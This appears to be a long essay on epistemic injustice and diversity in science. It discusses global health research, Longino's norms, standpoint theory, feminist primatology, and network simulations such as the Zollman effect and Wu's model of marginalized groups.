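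The New Orleans case shows how hard it is to identify a violation. The Environmental Protection Agency tested about 1,800 soil and sediment samples for almost 200 contaminants. It tested more in poorer and disproportionately Black neighbourhoods, because it concentrated on sites that exceeded regulatory limits or already worried the public. Residents of those areas learned little new, since many of the sites were known to be hazardous. Elsewhere the agency took no samples or stopped after one round, so residents could not be confident that they were safe. Irzık and Kurtulmuş therefore reject the assumption that unequal testing must be unjust. In their view, what matters is whether everyone could learn enough to decide. Fairer sampling would not have been enough, because there were no peer-reviewed studies of cancer risk for 70% of the contaminants found.

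### Health research across unequal countries

Researchers in rich countries often study the health of people in poor ones, and critics of this work have used nearly all the concepts above. Bhakuni and Abimbola (2021), in *Epistemic injustice in academic global health*, divide the problems into those about who produces knowledge and whose concepts they use, and those about the intended audience, as when researchers study a village but publish the results somewhere the villagers are unlikely to read them.

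Their best evidence concerns the division of labour. Michael Parker and Patricia Kingori studied researchers' views of international collaborations and noted that local scientists often provide samples or do fieldwork but have no part in analysing the data or developing theories. This fits Hookway's distinction closely. A review of collaborative health research in Africa from 2014 to 2016 found that local researchers were often "stuck in the middle" of the author list. The first and last positions usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who led it.

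Bhakuni and Abimbola interpret this pattern as a credibility deficit, but author order does not show why local researchers were listed in the middle. Their foreign colleagues may have underrated them, or may have raised the money, designed the study and written the paper. In the second case, the injustice, if there is one, lies in who gets the money and training to lead a study. *Unfair Knowledge Practices in Global Health* (2024), by Abimbola, van de Kamp and colleagues, collects complaints about such practices from a sample of literature in 12 journals. The collection can show what kinds of complaint exist and how people explain them, but not how common the practices are.

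Bhakuni and Abimbola's example from the Democratic Republic of Congo rests mainly on argument. Epidemiologists had attributed the spread of Ebola partly to mistrust that kept people from using the vaccines and medical care on offer. Richardson (2019), in the self-described "think piece" *On the coloniality of global public health*, objected that this left out the colonial history and economic exploitation that had made people mistrustful. Local people mentioned this history when asked. But the two explanations are compatible, since exploitation could have caused the mistrust, which could then have helped Ebola to spread. The epidemiologists' account would then be incomplete rather than false. It would also omit whether people had good reason for their mistrust, which Grasswick considers most important.

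Cheah, Lewycka and de Vries (2025), in *Tracing epistemic injustice in global antimicrobial resistance research*, apply similar ideas to infections that drugs no longer cure. Their commentary contains no new data but cites some relevant findings. A World Health Organization committee that set research priorities acknowledged that too many of its members came from Europe and the Americas. Most funding goes to basic research and new antibiotics, while problems that matter more in poorer countries, such as the lack of cheap diagnostic tests, get less attention.

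Cheah and colleagues cautiously infer that the first fact helps to explain the second, writing that epistemic injustice "may have created blind spots in policy". Other explanations are possible, including funders' preference for research that benefits their own countries. They also infer from a study of authors in American microbiology journals that women are probably under-represented in this field.

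Cheah and colleagues also cite a synthesis of ten studies on rapid malaria tests, which health workers introduced to reduce unnecessary malaria treatment. In Afghanistan, Uganda and Tanzania, the tests led to more antibiotic prescriptions. This is good evidence that a sensible policy can have unintended effects, but not that anyone ignored a warning. A clinician whose feverish patient tests negative for malaria may simply prescribe the next available drug. Cheah and colleagues say they are not addressing distributive injustice, but several barriers they describe, such as poor laboratories and too little paid time for research, are distributive.

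In *Epistemic injustice in climate health research*, Wild, Capon and colleagues (2026) make an argument that is almost entirely about values. They want researchers to adopt a broader idea of health, drawing on Indigenous traditions in which people cannot be well while their community or land is suffering. No experiment could decide whether "health" should have this meaning, although researchers who adopted it would measure different things.

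Wild and colleagues also propose using *dadirri*, an Aboriginal Australian practice of deep listening, which they expect to reveal health concerns that other methods miss. A study could test this by comparing *dadirri* with ordinary interviews, but they cite no such comparison. They warn against applying one community's knowledge worldwide, because it belongs to a particular place and because outsiders may exploit it. Such exploitation could amount to appropriation in Davis's sense.

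### Whether the concept has stretched too far

With so many categories available, almost any disagreement or inequality could seem to qualify as epistemic injustice. Bhakuni and Abimbola sometimes come close to using the term this broadly. They count it as a credibility deficit when editors prefer multi-country studies to single-country ones, and when researchers justify a project by citing a gap in the literature, because local people may already know the answer. Both habits can be unfair, but an editor may want results that hold in more than one place, and a researcher may want to test what local people believe. Bhakuni and Abimbola acknowledge that the boundaries of the concept in global health still need work.

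A February post on the blog of the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project (2024) complains that some campaigners attach the word "epistemic" to "injustice" to borrow authority from philosophy. Patients in mental health care sometimes speak to express themselves or because they need someone to listen, rather than to convince anyone of anything. A professional who ignores them may treat them badly without doing them a testimonial injustice. Detaining someone in hospital against their will may also be unjust for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

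*Decolonising Epistemic Injustice in Global Health* raises the more serious worry that writers in the field confuse respecting people with accepting what they say. The preprint's examples include snakebite treatment and the care of newborns' umbilical cords, where a false belief can kill. It recommends humility, ordinary standards of evidence and fair access to the means of inquiry.

This is a strong objection to treating all claims as equally credible, but Fricker doesn't call for that. She argues that credibility should match the evidence, which makes it wrong to believe in a bad remedy as well as to dismiss a good witness. A health worker can ask a mother why she puts ash on her baby's cord, take her reasons seriously and still tell her that the ash is dangerous. A January post on the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project's blog similarly argues that epistemic justice involves questioning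 and criticism as well as listening, and that people can resist careless uses of the concept without giving it up.

Fricker also wants to keep discriminatory epistemic injustice "bounded and specific", and excludes deliberate deception from it. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of murder. Ripley exploits the sexism of the victim's father, Greenleaf, to make him dismiss her as hysterical. Only Greenleaf does Marge a testimonial injustice, because prejudice makes him misjudge her, whereas Ripley knows she is right. The tobacco industry resembles Ripley because its own researchers knew by the early 1960s that smoking caused cancer. Its campaign violated Irzık and Kurtulmuş's third requirement, but it was not a prejudiced misjudgement of the scientists it opposed.

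On this view, having many categories helps keep the concept of epistemic injustice from being applied too broadly, as long as each category has conditions that a case can fail to meet. For example, paid advice given freely is not exploitation, and distrust without evidence does not result from a trust injustice. The concept becomes too broad when writers skip these conditions and infer a wrong from an unequal outcome, such as the order of authors' names.

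Clanchy reports David Ludwig's objection that attention is limited and that studying epistemic injustice amid deep poverty can distract from material needs. Precise definitions do not answer this objection. A hospital without a working laboratory may need money more than a theory of credibility. Irzık and Kurtulmuş concede that officials who lack the research to act justly do not wrong anyone as a knower just by lacking it, but they argue that some injustices cannot be found or corrected without new knowledge. More money for rebuilding New Orleans, for example, would not have helped residents learn which contaminants could cause cancer.

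## The argument that exclusion makes science worse

A gap in research left people in New Orleans unable to judge their own risk. Many philosophers think that unfair exclusion causes gaps like this one, and errors too, because research loses people who would have improved it. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions.
2. Researchers seldom examine an assumption that all of them share.
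3. People's social positions affect which assumptions, experiences and evidence they bring to research.
4. Unfair exclusion therefore removes some assumptions, experiences and evidence from research.
5. Other checks on error, such as replication, do not fully replace what research has lost.
6. Unfair exclusion therefore lowers the expected quality of research.

"Expected" quality means average quality over many cases, so the argument allows for exceptions, such as the version of Rosa's story in which she was mistaken. The first two premises come from the philosopher Helen Longino, and the third from standpoint theory.

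### How assumptions connect data to hypotheses

Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, points out that data and hypotheses often describe different things. For example, the data may be a correlation, while the hypothesis is that one thing causes another. Suppose that children with more books at home read better. Someone who assumes that reading improves mainly with practice will take this as evidence that books help, while someone who assumes that reading ability runs in families will take it as evidence that good readers buy books and have children who read well. The philosopher Wray explains that Longino was arguing against the positivists, who thought that the logical form of two sentences settled whether one was evidence for the other. If they were right, scientists would need no assumptions to get from data to a hypothesis.

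An assumption everyone shares can last a long time. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, describes the anthropologist Emily Martin's study of how biologists described human fertilization. Textbooks presented the egg as passive and the sperm as a vigorous competitor, and biologists thought the sperm entered the egg by thrusting. Researchers later realized that the sperm's thrust is too weak for this, and that structures on the egg's surface, which biologists had overlooked, play an active part.

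The same example supports the objection that evidence corrects assumptions no matter who holds them. Biologists discovered their mistake through ordinary research, and the sperm's thrust is weak whether a man or a woman measures it. The philosopher Susan Haack argues that science corrects itself through its standards and critical debate, so it did not need more women or feminists to get rid of gender bias. Cassandra Pinnick objects that nobody has produced data showing that marginalized people have an epistemic advantage. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, connects Pinnick's criticism with the more general worry that if evidence has to be open to everyone, it is unclear how one group could have privileged access to it.

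Longino considers observation and experiment the firmest grounds for judging a theory, and *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches* describes agreement with the evidence as the most important test for feminist empiricists generally. But evidence corrects an assumption only if someone collects it and sees that it matters. Biologists who think of the egg as passive have little reason to look for anything it does. Martin found that even after the egg's active role was discovered, some biologists described it as a femme fatale who traps the sperm. Haack is right that a field can correct itself without becoming more diverse, and Longino's premises suggest only that it will tend to do so later and less often than a more diverse field would.

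Critics can also reply that scientists have impartial ways to choose between theories that fit the data, such as preferring the simpler theory or the one that agrees better with accepted theories in other fields. Longino doubts that any such preference is a reliable guide to truth in every context. If the accepted theories neglect women, for example, scientists who prefer theories that agree with them will favour new theories that also neglect women. Some feminist scientists prefer novel theories for this reason, but Longino does not claim that novelty is a reliable guide in every context either.

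### Longino's norms, racists and cranks

Longino's remedy for hidden assumptions is criticism between scientists with different points of view. She sets out four norms that a community must meet for this to work:

1. **Forums.** The community has public places for criticizing evidence, methods and reasoning, such as journals and conferences.
2. **Uptake.** Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissent is not enough.
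3. **Shared standards.** Members judge theories by public standards, which show what makes a criticism relevant and which members can also criticize.
4. **Equality of intellectual authority.** Agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power.

A referee who discounts an author because of her sex violates the fourth norm, however good the journal is as a forum.

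This norm seems to let in people whom no scientific community should want. Dan Hicks calls this the "Nazi problem". If people with different values expose one another's assumptions, a community without racists should apparently recruit some. The norm might also seem to give cranks the same authority as experts.

Longino has a good answer about cranks. She says the fourth norm imposes "duties of inclusion" but does not give everyone equal authority regardless of their training or record. In later work she called this "tempered" equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), this means people can lose their equal standing by failing to respond to criticism. An inventor who keeps submitting the same perpetual motion machine and ignores every reply would lose that standing.

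Racists are a harder case, because some of them might answer their critics. Kristina Rolin argues that Nazis would be unlikely to comply with the norms, since their ideology conflicts with treating people as equals and learning from their criticism. Hicks had already warned that a Nazi minority could pretend to accept the norms while constantly undermining the discussion. A further rule requiring members to take part in good faith would keep them out, but Hicks thinks it would also exclude some feminists, including religious feminists who believe men and women should have different rights and duties.

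Bueter would accept that result, because a community can reasonably disqualify people who deny others equal standing in the discussion. This reply is sound, but somebody has to judge who is acting in good faith, and a majority could use that power against critics it dislikes. Kristen Intemann prefers to favour feminist values openly because she considers them better justified than racist or sexist ones. Bueter objects that people who do not share those values would probably dismiss the resulting science as biased.

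The numbered argument requires only that unfairly excluding people does harm. This claim is weaker than either side's position in this dispute, and accepting it does not commit anyone to recruiting believers in every doctrine.

### What standpoint theory claims

Standpoint theory is the view that social position shapes what people can know, and that critical reflection from a marginalized position can give some epistemic advantages. It began with the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than their employers to see how capitalism exploits them. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, call its distinctive claim the "inversion" thesis, because people whom others discount as knowers may understand some things better.

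Toole gives the example of an architect without disabilities who is hired to make a city block accessible. A wheelchair user with no design training may know more about what the block needs. Social position can also affect what evidence a researcher can collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that a community may admit male and female ethnographers to different places, and people may behave differently in front of each.

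Based on this idea, the philosopher Sandra Harding advised researchers to begin from the lives of marginalized people and to examine their own values and assumptions as critically as they examine their subject. An economist who followed this advice might have asked, as Phyllis Deane did, why GDP leaves out housework.

Standpoint theorists reject the view, which critics often attribute to them, that marginalized people automatically know better. According to *That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024), they reject it because it does not explain how being marginalized would produce knowledge, and because it cannot account for marginalized people who accept the ideas that justify their own oppression. Bueter gives the example of a woman who believes that women are bad at mathematics. For the philosopher Alison Wylie, a standpoint is a critical awareness of how power affects one's own knowledge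 and other people's, and it takes work to achieve. Carmita Wood, for example, experienced sexual harassment before she had a concept for it, and it took a group of women comparing their experiences to develop one.

Toole therefore separates the benefits of a marginalized position from those of a standpoint. A marginalized position can give people more evidence about how their society treats them and stronger reasons to pay attention to it. A standpoint requires something more like professional training, and people outside the marginalized group can achieve one too. This distinction also answers the worry about privileged access to evidence, since some people can have more evidence than others and still be able to share it.

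Standpoint theorists disagree about whether outsiders can achieve a standpoint. Sharon Crasnow has written that only people in the marginalized position can, which Harding denies. Tilton argues that if Crasnow is right, and if a standpoint gives knowledge available in no other way, as is commonly claimed, then privileged people could not understand important facts about other people's oppression and would have an excuse for not trying. Tilton's example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who focused a book about misogyny on straight, white women and explained that she would "inevitably" make a mess of going further.

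If Crasnow is right, exclusion can deprive science of knowledge that nobody else could supply, whereas Toole and Tilton's view implies that the remaining researchers could acquire it. The damage would then depend on whether they make the effort. The third premise is true on both views, but the loss is easier to repair if Toole and Tilton are right.

The premise applies to some subjects much more than others. Bueter accepts that theories in physics, chemistry and mathematics do not usually contain gender stereotypes. Standpoint theory gives no reason to think that women would have noticed a mistake about photons sooner than men, so an argument for including women in physics has to rest mainly on fairness and the loss of able physicists.

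### Demographic and cognitive diversity

In *Hidden Figures*, Peters distinguishes cognitive diversity from demographic diversity. A group has cognitive diversity if its members differ in information, experience or ways of thinking that are relevant to the task. It has demographic diversity if they differ in how they identify themselves and others socially, such as by gender or race. Longino's norms require different points of view, so demographic diversity helps only if it brings these or some other benefit.

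Identity can be a poor proxy for differences in thinking. A man and a woman who trained in the same laboratory may share nearly every assumption about cells, while two men from different disciplines may share few. In *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science*, the psychologist John Staddon argues that James Watson and Francis Crick, who discovered DNA's structure, were diverse only in expertise, since Watson knew the genetics of viruses and bacteria and Crick knew physics and X-ray crystallography. A team can also recruit directly for disagreement, as three researchers did when they reviewed gender bias in science together after publishing opposing views.

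Bueter concedes that the link is imperfect. Two gay people may disagree about whether gay couples should adopt children, but both are likely to have had experiences that clash with common beliefs about families, which makes each more likely to question those beliefs. Demographic diversity can also help a team challenge assumptions it hasn't noticed. The team can't advertise for someone to do this, as it could for a crystallographer it knew it needed, but including people with varied lives makes it more likely that someone will.

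Some experiments suggest that demographic diversity can help even when it adds no relevant knowledge. In Samuel Sommers's 2006 study of mock juries, white jurors in racially mixed groups raised more facts about the case and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups. Denise Loyd and colleagues found that people prepared less thoroughly for a meeting if they expected everyone there to be demographically alike. The psychologist Katherine Phillips, who worked on several of these studies, thinks that people in mixed groups expect disagreement and so reason more carefully. This effect is a separate reason to expect exclusion to make research worse. It does not support the third premise, since the people who join the group need not know anything new.

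The evidence for this effect is limited, because jurors and students in an experiment work together briefly, while scientists may collaborate for years and stop expecting surprises. Van Dijk and colleagues studied 97 diverse teams and found that discussion could also reduce performance when members misjudged one another's competence. Members expected women to do better at emotional tasks and men at mathematical ones, so those wrongly thought competent had too much influence. Bringing people into a group may therefore achieve little if prejudice still determines whom the group believes.

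Peters sees a similar risk with less visible differences, such as religion or politics. If everyone knows who belongs to which group, stereotypes and conflict may outweigh the benefits of diversity. If members know only that their group is mixed, they may still expect disagreement without knowing whom to stereotype. Philosophers have also studied diverse groups with computer simulations, which can vary one feature of a group at a time.

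### Competence and representation

Staddon's strongest objection is about competence. He was responding to a bibliometric study which found that under-represented groups introduced more new ideas in their doctoral theses but had less successful careers. He suggests that universities often select minorities by less demanding criteria, which would explain their less successful careers without any bias. He gives no figures for how often this happens. But if a laboratory does appoint a less able researcher for the sake of diversity, it gains a new perspective and loses some skill, and nothing in the numbered argument shows that this is worthwhile.

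The argument is about unfair exclusion, however, which itself reduces competence. A laboratory that rejects its best applicant out of prejudice gets a worse researcher. It can stop rejecting people out of prejudice without lowering its standards for anyone.

Staddon also argues that a small and culturally uniform group of mostly white men created modern science. This shows that a uniform group can make great discoveries, but not that a more varied one would have made fewer, because most other people had no chance to take part.

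The fourth premise would still be true without the word "unfair". If members of some group prefer other careers, research loses the same experiences as if prejudice had kept them out. Science can also benefit while an injustice continues. Carla Fehr describes "epistemic free-riding", in which a research community gains from the ideas of a few people from marginalized groups but employs them in insecure, badly paid jobs. The quality of a community's research is therefore an unreliable guide to how fairly the community treats people.

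Even a fair selection may bring in only the most privileged members of a marginalized group. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, retell a story from the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who is Black. A journalist who was not Black offered him an article she had been planning, because she had "no idea what it is like to be Black". Táíwò worries that such deference may strengthen the forms of power it is meant to fight. One reason for concern is that a professor may know a lot about being a Black academic and little about being a Black farm worker. Universities and committees select people by education and connections, so the members of a group who reach them may differ from those who do not. Many of the patients who promoted the term "Long Covid", for example, were academics or doctors.

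Tilton and Toole respond that standpoint theory calls for including people, not deferring to them. Deferring means adopting someone else's judgement as one's own. People who always defer never learn to ask good questions about other people's lives or to look for evidence themselves. A researcher who includes someone can question what they say, and does not have to treat them as a spokesperson for everyone like them.

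Someone does not have to be typical of a group to notice a bad assumption, which answers part of the objection. Standpoint theorists also value people who know two social settings, such as a Black scientist in a mostly white department, who can compare what colleagues assume with what happens elsewhere. But a professor on a committee cannot supply evidence about lives they have not lived, so a team that wants to know about farm workers still has to ask some of them.

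### Whether other checks are enough

Haack's defence of self-correction applies again to the fifth premise. Scientists repeat experiments, review one another's papers and combine many studies into one analysis. If these methods caught every error, exclusion might narrow the questions scientists ask but would not make their answers less accurate.

In practice, the methods miss a lot. John Ioannidis and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, found that scientists rarely attempt replications and that results persist in the literature after other studies have contradicted them. Peer reviewers also have biases, including a tendency to be conservative. Scientists could reduce these problems by replicating more studies and reviewing them better, without including anyone new.

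More replication would not solve every problem, because a faithful replication repeats the original study's assumptions. If observers watch mostly the males in a troop of monkeys and conclude that males run the troop, a second team that copies their method will also watch mostly males. It will probably reach the same conclusion, which will then look stronger, and the mistake will stay hidden until someone questions the method.

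### Females in primatology

Primatology is the example that feminist philosophers of science cite most readily. According to Bueter, primatologists until the 1970s concentrated on competition, aggression and dominance among males, and described males as active and females as passive and nurturing. This picture agreed with influential theories. Darwin had emphasized competition between males for mates, and in 1948 Angus Bateman reported from experiments on fruit flies that males vary much more than females in how many offspring they have. Primatologists also tended to generalize from one species, such as baboons, to all primates and then to humans.

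Primatology changed as more women and more feminists entered the field. Researchers such as Sarah Hrdy and Linda Fedigan paid attention to competition between females, females who mated with many males, and relations between adults and infants. Others studied cooperation between males. The new observations contradicted the idea that females were unimportant to social life. Primatologists came to ask a broader range of questions, gather more complete evidence and describe females more accurately.

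A rival explanation is that sampling methods improved. In 1974 Jeanne Altmann criticized field studies for not explaining how observers chose what to record. Many had used what she called ad libitum sampling, in which observers write down as much as they can of whatever they see. This is useful for getting ideas but gives weak evidence, because people notice what is dramatic or what they already expect. Altmann recommended focal sampling, in which the observer decides in advance which animal or group to watch, which kinds of behaviour to record, and for how long. In a troop with 10 males and 30 females, an observer who follows each animal for half an hour will spend 5 hours on males and 15 on females, even if the males' fights are more dramatic.

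Men could use this method as easily as women, and it could have corrected the old account either way. This fits Haack's view that better methods remove bias. Altmann was a woman, but this does not refute Haack's view, because Altmann's argument applies to observers' expectations of every kind.

But sampling methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation. As Bueter notes, focal sampling does not guarantee unbiased results. It does not tell observers which animals to choose, so a team could apply it perfectly while following only males. Several other disciplines also began to abandon male-centred theories at about the same time, during the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s, and a new way to watch monkeys would not explain that. Most plausibly, new researchers and new ideas changed what primatologists wanted to know about females, and focal sampling gave them better evidence to answer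 those questions.

The timing does not show whether the women themselves made the difference. The women's movement may also have changed the questions men asked, which would support Toole's view that outsiders can achieve a feminist standpoint. Bueter answers Pinnick's demand for data by pointing to the many case studies of gender bias and its correction. These cases show that including people can help correct a field, but philosophers chose many of them because a correction took place, so they do not show how often women entered a field and its theories stayed the same.

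Old field notes might provide a better test. If men and women who used focal sampling in the same years chose to follow female animals equally often, this would suggest that the method or the wider movement mattered more than the observer's sex.

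## Computer models of groups that ignore some of their members

Philosophers can run a simulated scientific community thousands of times and change only who listens to whom. Nobody can do this with a real field, such as by rerunning the history of primatology without the women who joined it to see whether the field would have corrected itself anyway. Many of these simulations use a model called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays out more often, but can only learn how often a machine pays by playing it.

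### Four researchers and two treatments

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives a medical example. Four researchers can use an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old one works, but the new one may be better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses whichever treatment they think is probably better. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one.

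One way to get Zollman's figures is to suppose that each researcher treats one patient per round, and that the new treatment works for 60% of patients if it is the better one and 40% if it is the worse one. A recovery is then 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is better (0.6 / 0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. By Bayes' theorem, researchers multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5 for each recovery they hear about, and divide them by 1.5 for each failure:

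new odds = old odds × 1.5^(recoveries − failures)

At the start, the four researchers think the new treatment is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% likely to be better, so only C and D try it. It is better, but neither patient recovers, which has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). If everyone hears both results, D's odds fall from 1.94 to 1.94 / 1.5² = 0.86, a probability of 46%. The others are even less confident, so all four use the old treatment from then on and never discover their mistake.

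Suppose that D ignores C's result out of prejudice. D knows of only one failure, so D's odds are 1.94 / 1.5 = 1.29, a probability of 56%. D therefore tries the new treatment again. If D's next two patients recover, C becomes confident enough to try it again too.

| Researcher | At the start | After two failures, if everyone listens | After two failures, if D ignores C | After D's next two patients recover |
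|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% | 74% |

In this version, D does C a testimonial injustice and so saves the better treatment. This is partly luck, since D's next patient had a 40% chance of not recovering, in which case D would have given up too. If the new treatment had been worse, D's persistence would only have exposed more patients to it.

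### When less communication helps

Zollman simulated larger communities of such researchers, which modellers call agents, and varied who could see whose results. In a complete network, every agent sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each sees only its two neighbours' results. Across 10,000 runs of each, agents in a cycle settled on the better option more often than those in a complete network, but took much longer.

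Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect. In a complete network, a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once and can lead them all to abandon the better option. In a cycle, the same results discourage only a few agents, while others keep testing that option and may get better results. Good results also spread more slowly in a cycle, which is why cycles take longer.

Zollman's simulations posed a very hard problem. The better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, so 1,000 trials of the better option would produce one extra success on average, while chance typically shifts the count by about 16. Zollman thought the effect would persist if the options were less alike. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested this by rerunning the model with many other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

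In simulations, the advantage of cycles over complete networks mostly disappeared when the problem got easier. With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials per round, it fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained less from cycles. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks found the better option in 99.12% of runs and cycles in 100%, but complete networks took 20 rounds on average and cycles took 1,977. The advantage was largest when agents were few, made few trials per round and had to choose between very similar options.

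The effect may still occur in real groups. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments with human participants that found some evidence of it, including one in which less connected groups seemed to do better at difficult searches. But they point out that scientists have better ways than ignoring good data to avoid giving up on an option too early. Some researchers can keep investigating an option that looks unpromising, or a field can require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory.

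### When one group ignores another

In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) used the bandit model to study testimonial injustice. Agents in a dominant group use only one another's results, while agents in a marginalized group use everyone's. Wu made the neglect one-sided because marginalized people often cannot safely ignore those who have power over them. The two groups are equally good at testing the options.

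The communities had 3, 6, 12 or 18 agents, of whom between one sixth and two thirds were marginalized. One option succeeded half the time and the better one between 51% and 80% of the time. Each agent started with a random level of confidence and made 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials per round. Wu ran every combination 10,000 times and counted agents as having learned the truth if they became and stayed more than 99% confident in the better option.

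The marginalized group learned the truth more often than the dominant group at every setting, and faster, partly because its members had more information. A run could end with the marginalized agents right and the dominant agents wrong, but not the reverse, because the marginalized agents would have kept hearing about the dominant group's successes.

Wu's more surprising result is that, except on easy problems, marginalized agents also learned the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone. Both received the same number of reports, so information alone does not explain the difference. The Zollman effect does. Dominant agents hear about fewer failures, so they are slower to abandon the better option after a run of bad luck. Marginalized agents then learn from the dominant agents' persistence, as C learned from D's.

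The dominant group makes more mistakes when it ignores the others. If 6 of 18 agents are marginalized, the dominant agents learn like an isolated community of 12, and smaller communities of this kind make more mistakes. The community as a whole also learned the truth less often, and more slowly, than one in which everyone listened. But Wu counts a community as successful only if every member learns the truth, so a run in which only the marginalized agents are right counts as a failure. This criterion makes sense if the dominant group decides which treatment patients get, but it is too strict if the marginalized agents can act on what they know.

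In another version, agents mostly had contact with their own group. The marginalized group still learned the truth more often, even when its members had no more sources than dominant agents did, though in that case it usually took longer.

Wu also simulated dominant agents who discount the marginalized group's results rather than ignore them. Wu's rule simplifies to:

new confidence = (1 − *m*) × the confidence a fair hearer would have + *m* × old confidence

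Here *m* is the size of the discount, from 0 for a fair hearer to 1 for one who ignores the result. If a success should raise an agent's confidence from 70% to 78%, a discount of 0.8 raises it only to about 72%. Since dominant agents still learned something from the others, the two groups eventually agreed and so were right equally often, but the marginalized group reached its conclusion sooner. The community as a whole took longer to reach one than a community without discounting. Its accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and tended to be higher when the discount was heavy and the marginalized group was large.

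Discounting testimony therefore does not always make a group less accurate. Wu does not think this justifies the practice, because discounting people's results is still unjust and gives them little reason to keep sharing them. If they stopped, the dominant group would be as badly off as if it ignored them.

Wu offers the model as one possible explanation of standpoint theory's inversion thesis. Wu's marginalized agents gain an advantage only because they hear more than the dominant agents do, whereas the usual explanation is that marginalized people have special experience and reflect critically on their position. Zollman, commenting on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, adds that the model does not fit groups who are shut out of education and so cannot get the dominant group's evidence. Wu also points out that the model describes companies that gain an advantage by reading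 academic research while keeping their own results secret.

### Distrust between groups and pressure to conform

In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, Fazelpour and Steel modelled two groups that distrust each other equally. They wanted to know whether demographic diversity could help a team without adding cognitive diversity, as the study of mock juries suggested. In another experiment, ethnically mixed groups trading property in a fictional market priced it more accurately than uniform groups. The experimenters thought people in the uniform groups had trusted one another's judgement too readily.

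In the model, agents multiply data from the other group by a trust factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.1, 1,000 trials by an outsider count as 100. Fazelpour and Steel ran each setting 10,000 times, using a problem as hard as Zollman's. In complete networks, communities with almost no trust between the groups (a factor of 0.005) did worst, and those with full trust (a factor of 1) did second worst, behind communities with a factor of 0.025.

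The benefit of distrust was greatest when the two groups were about the same size. It was slight in cycles, which already limit the spread of results that mislead by chance, and very strong distrust seriously harmed cycles. Distrust also slowed cycles down, while complete networks with moderate distrust stayed fairly fast.

Fazelpour and Steel acknowledge that this distrust is unjustified, since both groups produce equally good data. If it came from prejudice, each group would be doing the other a testimonial injustice. The model is awkward support for diversity, because its mixed communities do better only when each group wrongly discounts the other's data. Fazelpour and Steel warn managers not to stir up distrust between employees, and the remedies that Rosenstock and colleagues propose could prevent hasty agreement without distrust.

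Their second simulation concerns people who privately disagree with their group but go along with it. Agents score each option by combining how often they think it succeeds with how many members of their own group chose it in the last round:

score = (1 − κ) × believed success rate + κ × (own group members who chose it / size of the whole community)

The parameter κ (kappa) measures the desire to conform. Suppose that κ is 0.02 and that nine of ten agents chose option A. The tenth chose B, believing that B succeeds 51% of the time and A 50%. If all ten belong to one group, A scores 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.508 and B scores 0.98 × 0.51 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.502, so the dissenter switches to A. If five of the ten belong to another group, only four of the agents who chose A put pressure on the dissenter. A's score falls to 0.498, below B's 0.502, so the dissenter continues to test B.

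When the desire to conform was weak, mixed communities did better than uniform ones, and even one outsider helped. When it was stronger, uniform communities did better, because mixed ones tended to split into two groups that each settled on a different option.

In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin simulated communities whose members mostly associate with people like themselves. These communities generally did better than ones with random contacts, but the advantage was not reliable, because pressure to conform harmed them more than it harmed the random ones.

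### Diverse teams and expert teams

Agents in bandit models may know different things, but they all reason in the same way. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in 2004 in which agents search for solutions in different ways. The possible solutions form a circle, and each has a value. Every agent has its own list of step sizes. An agent with steps of 1, 6 and 3 first checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then tries its other steps in turn, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a team, each agent starts where the previous one stopped.

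Hong and Page found that, under certain conditions, a team of randomly chosen agents beat a team of the agents that did best alone. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also presented a theorem that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its conclusion adds little to its assumptions. The theorem assumes that even the best agent sometimes gets stuck, but that some other agent can always find an improvement. It also assumes a population so large that the top performers are all copies of the single best agent. These copies all get stuck at the same points, while a large enough random team includes someone who can find an improvement. The theorem therefore compares a team that always finds the best solution with what is effectively one person who sometimes doesn't.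 Thompson added that the simulation is unrelated to the theorem and does not support the social applications that Hong and Page suggested.

Thompson is right that the theorem is weak evidence about real teams, because it cannot show that they meet its assumptions. The simulation's result does not depend on the theorem, but it does vary with the problem the teams are solving. When Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the landscape in 2019, random teams did better than expert teams on rugged landscapes, where neighbouring solutions can have very different values, and worse on smooth ones.

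These results are not directly about demographic diversity, since the agents in the models have no social identities. Page later wrote that identity diversity helps only if it brings relevant differences in skill or knowledge. Fazelpour and Steel reply that a model without identities cannot establish that claim, because it leaves out how identity affects whom people trust.

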